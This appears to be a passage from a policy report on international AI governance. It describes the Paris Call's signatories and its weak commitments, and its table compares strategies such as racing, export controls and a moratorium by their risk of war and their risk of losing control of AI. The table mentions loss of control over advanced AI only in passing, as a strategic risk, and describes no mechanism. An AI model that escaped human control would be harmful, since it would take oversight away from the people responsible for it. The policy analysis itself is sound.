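The 9 November Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has international support, but its commitments are weaker. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it was signed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

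None of these agreements or offers binds rival states. The White House accord covers American companies, and the Paris Call includes neither of the two leading powers. Altman and Brockman's limits are still only a proposal to companies. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November come closest because they involve both governments, but neither government has published terms that an inspector could check.

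The table compares the main courses of action.

| Course | Risk of war | Risk of losing control | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for a lead | Higher | Higher, unless the leader gains enough time and spends it on safety | The lead is large and the leader stops in time |
| Faster, visible progress | Lower if rivals can observe it | Probably higher | Rivals disclose enough |
| Export controls | Probably higher | Slightly lower if companies use the delay for safety | Computing power stays scarce and important |
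| Rideout | Lower | Little direct change | No early lead becomes permanent |
| AI cartel | Lower | Little direct change | Cheating brings only small, short-lived gains |
| Agreed capability limits | Lower if both powers comply | Lower | Developers can measure capability reliably |
| Moratorium | Lower while it holds, higher if states suspect cheating | Much lower while it holds | Inspectors find secret projects in time |
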